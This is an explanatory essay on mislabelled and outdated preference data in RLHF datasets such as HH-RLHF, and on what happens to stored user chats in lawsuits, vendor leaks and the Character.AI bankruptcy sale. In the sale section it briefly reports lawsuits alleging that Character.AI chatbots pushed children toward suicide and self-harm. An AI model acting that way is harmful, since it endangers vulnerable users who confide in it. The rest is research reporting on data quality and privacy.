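Estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF range from about 15% to 39%. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine randomly chosen pairs alongside similar ones, and it flagged about 15%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels that a trained model disagreed with.

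These figures can't all measure the same thing, and some of the supposed errors are probably contested labels. When Song and colleagues asked three language models from different companies to judge suspicious pairs from the test data, all three agreed on only 48% of them, so a method that treats every disagreement as an error will find many errors.

### What cleaning the labels changed

Song and colleagues looked for pairs whose labels contradict those of similar pairs. For each pair, they showed a model a similar pair with its label as an example, then checked whether the example made the original pair's recorded label more or less likely. This flagged about 8,500 pairs, and a language model confirmed that 3,873 were flawed. In some of these, raters had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

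The team then trained the same model on the original data and on a version with the flawed pairs reversed or removed. With the repaired data, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.0% on the standard test and from 69.2% to 69.8% on a test set with its own errors corrected. These gains come from a single full run per version, although shorter repeats also favoured the repaired data.

If about 15% of the labels are faulty, the dataset has some 24,000 flawed pairs, and the team had repaired only a sixth of them. The unrepaired pairs may have done more harm than the ones it fixed, so bad labels may matter more than they appear to.

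Wrong labels in a test set penalize models for giving the better answer. Song and colleagues confirmed 191 errors among 8,552 test pairs, and three current models disagreed with the recorded label on 73% to 83% of those 191 pairs. A developer that uses old feedback to choose between candidate models can therefore let outdated labels influence a release without training on any of them.

Other attempts at cleaning had larger effects, some of them harmful. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tried 13 methods on four widely used datasets. The most reliable was to remove a pair when most of six reward models disagreed with its label. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave to the trained models' replies.

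| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing disputed labels helped on HH-RLHF, as *RLTHF* also found, but halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a gain from reversing the labels on the weakest 20% of pairs. Removal seems safer when the judge might be wrong, because wrongly removing a pair only loses data, while wrongly reversing one trains the model toward the opposite of what the rater meant. The scores in the table could also be skewed if the voting reward models and the one that graded the results share the same biases.

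Developers can't clean a dataset they don't know they are using. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular chatbot training datasets back through their sources to a family of 430 datasets. One of them, open-instruct-v1, included both a dataset and a larger collection that already contained it, so 46% of its records were redundant. This kind of overlap also duplicates any outdated labels in the shared data.

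Li and colleagues also found that datasets inherit faults from earlier ones unnoticed. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contained 38% of the questions in a well-known test, although its makers had never added that test. It had inherited the questions from earlier datasets. Later datasets could inherit outdated preference labels in the same way, and these would be harder to recognise than test questions with a known source.

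### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Copies of a faulty dataset often remain in use after its publisher withdraws it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied two image collections that their creators had taken down in 2019 after criticism over privacy. MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of well-known people's faces, and DukeMTMC contained video of people on a university campus.

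The researchers examined a fifth of the papers that cited each collection or a derivative of it. In this sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times, so the full totals were probably about five times as high. An earlier post by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, had counted at least 135 papers that used the DukeMTMC data after its removal.

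After DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were withdrawn, Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two datasets with its images were still available. MS-Celeb-1M survived on file-sharing sites, in five derived datasets and in models trained on it. Of 21 online projects that offered such models, only three repeated the original restriction to non-commercial research. Neither withdrawal came with a clear official notice to stop using the data, so some researchers may not have known they should.

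There is some evidence that use of withdrawn datasets eventually declines. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. The two searches may have differed in scope, and neither covered companies' private use. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that there was still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and recommends leaving a permanent notice where people used to download it.

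Public feedback datasets can spread in the same ways as these images. If Anthropic withdrew HH-RLHF, the withdrawal would stop very few people who already have a copy from using it, and it wouldn't change the 200 or more models trained on the data. A developer has much more control over feedback it has never published.

### Whether later training washes old labels out

The case against worrying about old labels is fairly strong. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the trained model agreed with only 41% of the flawed labels, worse than chance, compared with 71% of the clean ones. The model had learned a general rule from the correct pairs and applied it even to pairs whose labels contradicted that rule. However, a language model had picked out the flawed pairs, so it may have chosen labels that language models tend to reject.

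Stronger models can also do better than the labels they learn from. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones. The large models often outperformed the smaller ones on new pairs from the same dataset. On similar datasets, this advantage often shrank, and sometimes the large model did worse than the small one. A new model may therefore avoid the errors in old labels on familiar subjects but repeat them elsewhere.

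Old pairs may have less influence simply because another model wrote the responses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *InCo-DPO* that models already thoroughly trained as assistants learned less from a stronger model's responses than from their own, while a lightly trained model did better with the stronger model's responses. This suggests that, for a leading chatbot, fresh pairs will have more effect in DPO than pairs from earlier generations.

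Developers' practices also provide some protection. OpenAI said in 2025 that each GPT-4o update involved new training after the pre-trained stage, so an update need not inherit every habit of the last one. But in the first step of that training, the model imitated ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so old habits could still carry over. Nie and colleagues saw no harm from old labels in their character chatbots, though their rules had hardly changed. Son and colleagues reduced the harm from artificial preference changes by giving old labels less weight.

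All of this suggests that a minority of outdated labels loses its influence when plenty of newer labels cover the same subjects. But when a model inherits its predecessor's weights, time or further training may not be enough to remove that influence. If the old labels favoured a referral by 60% to 40% and the new ones favour a careful answer by 55% to 45%, two rounds of ideal training at the same β would only return the odds to where they started. On subjects that the new labels don't cover, the old preference could last indefinitely.

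None of these studies follows the same outdated labels through several generations of models, which would answer the question most directly. A developer could train two otherwise identical versions of one pre-trained model, one with outdated labels on medical questions and the other with corrected labels. It would then train three further generations of each version on the same current labels, and compare how often the two refuse medical questions after each generation.

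The developer should run this separately for successors that inherit the weights, successors that imitate selected responses, and successors that inherit only the reward model. One group should imitate the responses from a different base model, since subliminal learning mostly fails there. Each comparison needs several runs, because two models trained on identical data also differ somewhat by chance. It also needs enough questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two refusal rates near p, one needs roughly

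16p(1 − p)/d²

questions for each model. For a difference of two percentage points around a refusal rate of 10%, that is about 3,600.

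## What happens to stored feedback in lawsuits, breaches and company sales

A developer has to keep feedback records for years to track outdated labels through several generations of models. During that time, a court may order the developer to preserve or hand over conversations, a supplier may leak them, or a new owner may acquire them. The person who asked about ibuprofen probably didn't consider these risks when they pressed thumbs-down.

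Most of the evidence concerns ordinary chat logs, but the same things can happen to rated conversations.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles, and other news publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had reproduced their work. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI hadn't said whether it would by 13 May 2025, when she ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Her order, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy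 law required it.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and businesses that use the models through their own software. It did not affect Enterprise and Edu accounts, or businesses whose data OpenAI never stores. In June 2025 the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to change the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order applied whatever a user's reason for deleting a chat, though his reasoning may well be true of a few users.

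OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed by the parties, no longer required OpenAI to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but required it to keep the other chats it had already set aside. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of named websites, wherever the users were.

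Suppose a user in Chicago and a user in Dublin each deleted a chat in June 2025. OpenAI has been free to delete its copy of the Dublin chat since September 2025. Its copy of the Chicago chat probably still exists, with no date set for deletion. OpenAI keeps such chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team can open, and uses them only to meet its legal duties.

### Why a deletion schedule gives way

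In the United States, a company facing a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion of relevant records. This suspension, called a litigation hold, exists because a defendant could otherwise destroy evidence against it and claim the deletion was routine. If a court finds that a company destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, it can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company.

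Two of the GDPR's exceptions to erasure might cover such a hold. The exception for legal duties applies only to duties under the law of the EU or a member state, so an American order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims isn't expressly limited to European courts, but it applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary. OpenAI could more easily argue necessity for a chat that repeats a newspaper article than for one about ibuprofen. On whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, attributes the later release of European chats from the hold to privacy compliance. That release removed much of the conflict but didn't settle whether OpenAI should have kept those chats over the summer.

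### Handing over chats nobody had deleted

The publishers also asked for a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, so the sample excluded the chats that OpenAI had saved from deletion in 2025. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million without personal details. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

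The judges thought users' privacy was sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of personal details, and an existing order limiting what the parties may do with evidence. Stein added that users had given OpenAI their chats voluntarily, unlike people whose calls are secretly recorded. Even chats unrelated to journalism counted as relevant, because they might support OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. A conversation may therefore be disclosed even if its subject has no connection to the dispute.

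According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, Anthropic had already been willing to produce five million conversations in another case, and Wang and the Times both relied on this.

Removing personal details caused a further dispute. According to the publishers' joint motion for penalties against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the company's first delivery contained over 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the delivery unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Stored feedback redacted this heavily would also be unusable for training.

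In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymised conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as recently discovered. OpenAI had objected that one such collection, of 78 million chats, contained only copies from the same logs as the sample. A feedback store also consists of copies, so a developer should expect that courts can order it to produce the store even after the originals are gone.

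In a motion filed in July 2026, the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of chats after the lawsuit began and of continuing to do so after the May 2025 order. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion yet, and it had not ruled on fair use by early November, when Rijo (2026) described the case in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### What the retained chats were good for

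OpenAI fought the release of the full sample of 20 million chats, then used it in its own defence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI argued in an October 2026 brief that its expert had found only 24 word-for-word copies in the sample. That is about one copy per 830,000 chats. A random 10,000 records per model generation would be enough for most audits, but would almost certainly have contained no such copies.

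The publishers object that the sample is skewed, partly because OpenAI had to replace over a million of the selected chats after deleting them. The replacements alone probably matter little. Even if the deleted chats had contained copies ten times as often as the rest, the original sample would have had about 35 copies instead of 24. But that calculation doesn't cover the billions of chats the publishers say were already missing, or their complaint that the sample has too few chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles online.

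Other claimants need only one person's records. Families have sued Character.AI, a service on which users talk to AI characters, alleging that its chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm. The chatbot's messages to the particular child are central to such a case. A company can preserve that child's account as soon as it learns of the claim, without keeping everyone else's. But it has to be able to find the account, which is a reason not to de-link chats from accounts too early.

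Both kinds of case show that old conversations can be valuable evidence, including for people the company has harmed. They support keeping a large random sample for a limited time and preserving individual accounts when a dispute arises, but give much weaker support for storing every rated conversation for five years in case somebody sues.

### Leaks from labelling firms

Feedback often leaves the developer's own systems because outside firms employ many of the raters. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest of these firms, had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The publication's reporters read thousands of pages, including rater instructions marked confidential and documents with contractors' private email addresses, pay details and notes about who was suspected of cheating. Scale AI turned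 off public sharing and announced an investigation.

The reporting did not indicate that anyone had broken into Scale AI's systems or that users' chats had leaked in bulk. The raters were most clearly exposed. A note that a rater may have cheated could keep that person from getting work elsewhere, and the rater might never learn of the note or be able to dispute it. A developer should therefore store raters' names, pay and performance notes separately from their labels. The leaked instructions contained little personal information, and such a leak does less harm to a developer that publishes its rules.

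The risk grows with the number of firms that hold a copy and the number of years they keep it. Suppose each firm has a 2% chance of a leak in any year, independently of the others. If one firm holds the data for one year, the risk is 2%. If five firms hold it for five years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%.

A developer can reduce its exposure to breaches by having labelling firms delete their copies of the feedback as soon as they finish a project. This is true even though the risks at different firms aren't independent, since several may use the same vulnerable software.

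### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and sought to sell its assets, including its users' chats, although it had promised in its privacy policy not to sell personal information. US bankruptcy law allows a court to approve a sale that departs from such a policy if an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed and no one has shown that the sale would violate other laws.

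The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the treatment of user data in the sale of Character.ai, but the draft contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 16 November, Smirks and Pangs, a company formed a day before it bid, signed a $10 million deal that put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The sale depended on a court order transferring the chats without users' further consent, and the promises about their privacy would end at closing (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

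Forty-two attorneys general then asked the court to reject the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their objection from a press release by California's attorney general. The objection concerned more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

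On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The purchase includes the brand, the apps and the AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). User data will move with the platform, except for minors' accounts and data, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026). The sale still needs the court's approval. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 7 and 8 December.

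Leaving out the minors' data improves on the earlier deal, but incompletely. Children who registered as adults will presumably be in the transferred data. If Character.AI trained its models on minors' chats, the buyer also gets whatever those models retained. Someone also has to decide what to do with the excluded chats. Deleting them might destroy evidence that families need, while keeping them would leave millions of children's conversations with a company that no longer has a business.

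Adults get less protection. The winning bid for the whole platform comes to about $1.50 per US account, so the chats can't have added much per person to what creditors receive. A user who had told a "therapist" character about an illness might reasonably have paid more than that to have the conversation deleted.

### Comparing safeguards

No single safeguard works equally well in all three situations.

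| Safeguard | In a lawsuit | In a breach | In a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting raw chats sooner | Helps until a preservation duty begins | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to sell |
| Storing labels apart from chats | Weak, because a court can demand both | Strong if a thief reaches only the labels | Lets the company sell labels without chats |
| Limiting who can read chats | Reduces the number of readers | Strong against careless staff and suppliers | Lasts only until the new owner changes the limits |
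| Terms that bind a buyer | No effect | No effect | Strong if a court will enforce them |

Shorter retention is the only measure that helps in lawsuits, breaches and company sales alike. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues against OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it no longer than needed.

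A long lawsuit weakens this protection, though. Suppose one developer deletes all raw chats after a month and another after five years, and a court then stops both from deleting anything for four and a half months. The first then has 5.5 months of chats and the second has 64.5, nearly twelve times as many. If the hold lasts three years, the second has less than three times as many. Developers can avoid this buildup only by never storing chats, as OpenAI does for some business customers. Chats that aren't stored can't be used as feedback, but a developer could still avoid storing the ones nobody rates.

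Encryption could have a similar effect. *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes plans for encryption on users' own devices, intended to make their chats unreadable even to OpenAI. OpenAI would then be unable to train on those chats or give a court a readable copy. To collect feedback, it would have to ask users to send a readable copy with their rating. The ibuprofen user could see what they were sharing and remove the name of their tablets first.

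Contracts are most useful with labelling firms, because a developer can refuse to work with a firm that won't agree to delete its copies or limit access to them. National Law Review advises businesses that buy AI services to settle in advance what the vendor keeps, for how long, and how it will respond if a court demands the records. Ordinary users can't negotiate such terms. A developer could promise to delete their raw conversations before any sale unless they consent again, but if it went bankrupt, its creditors would have a reason to challenge that promise. Deleting the conversations on schedule, while the company is solvent, protects users without relying on a bankruptcy court to enforce a promise.
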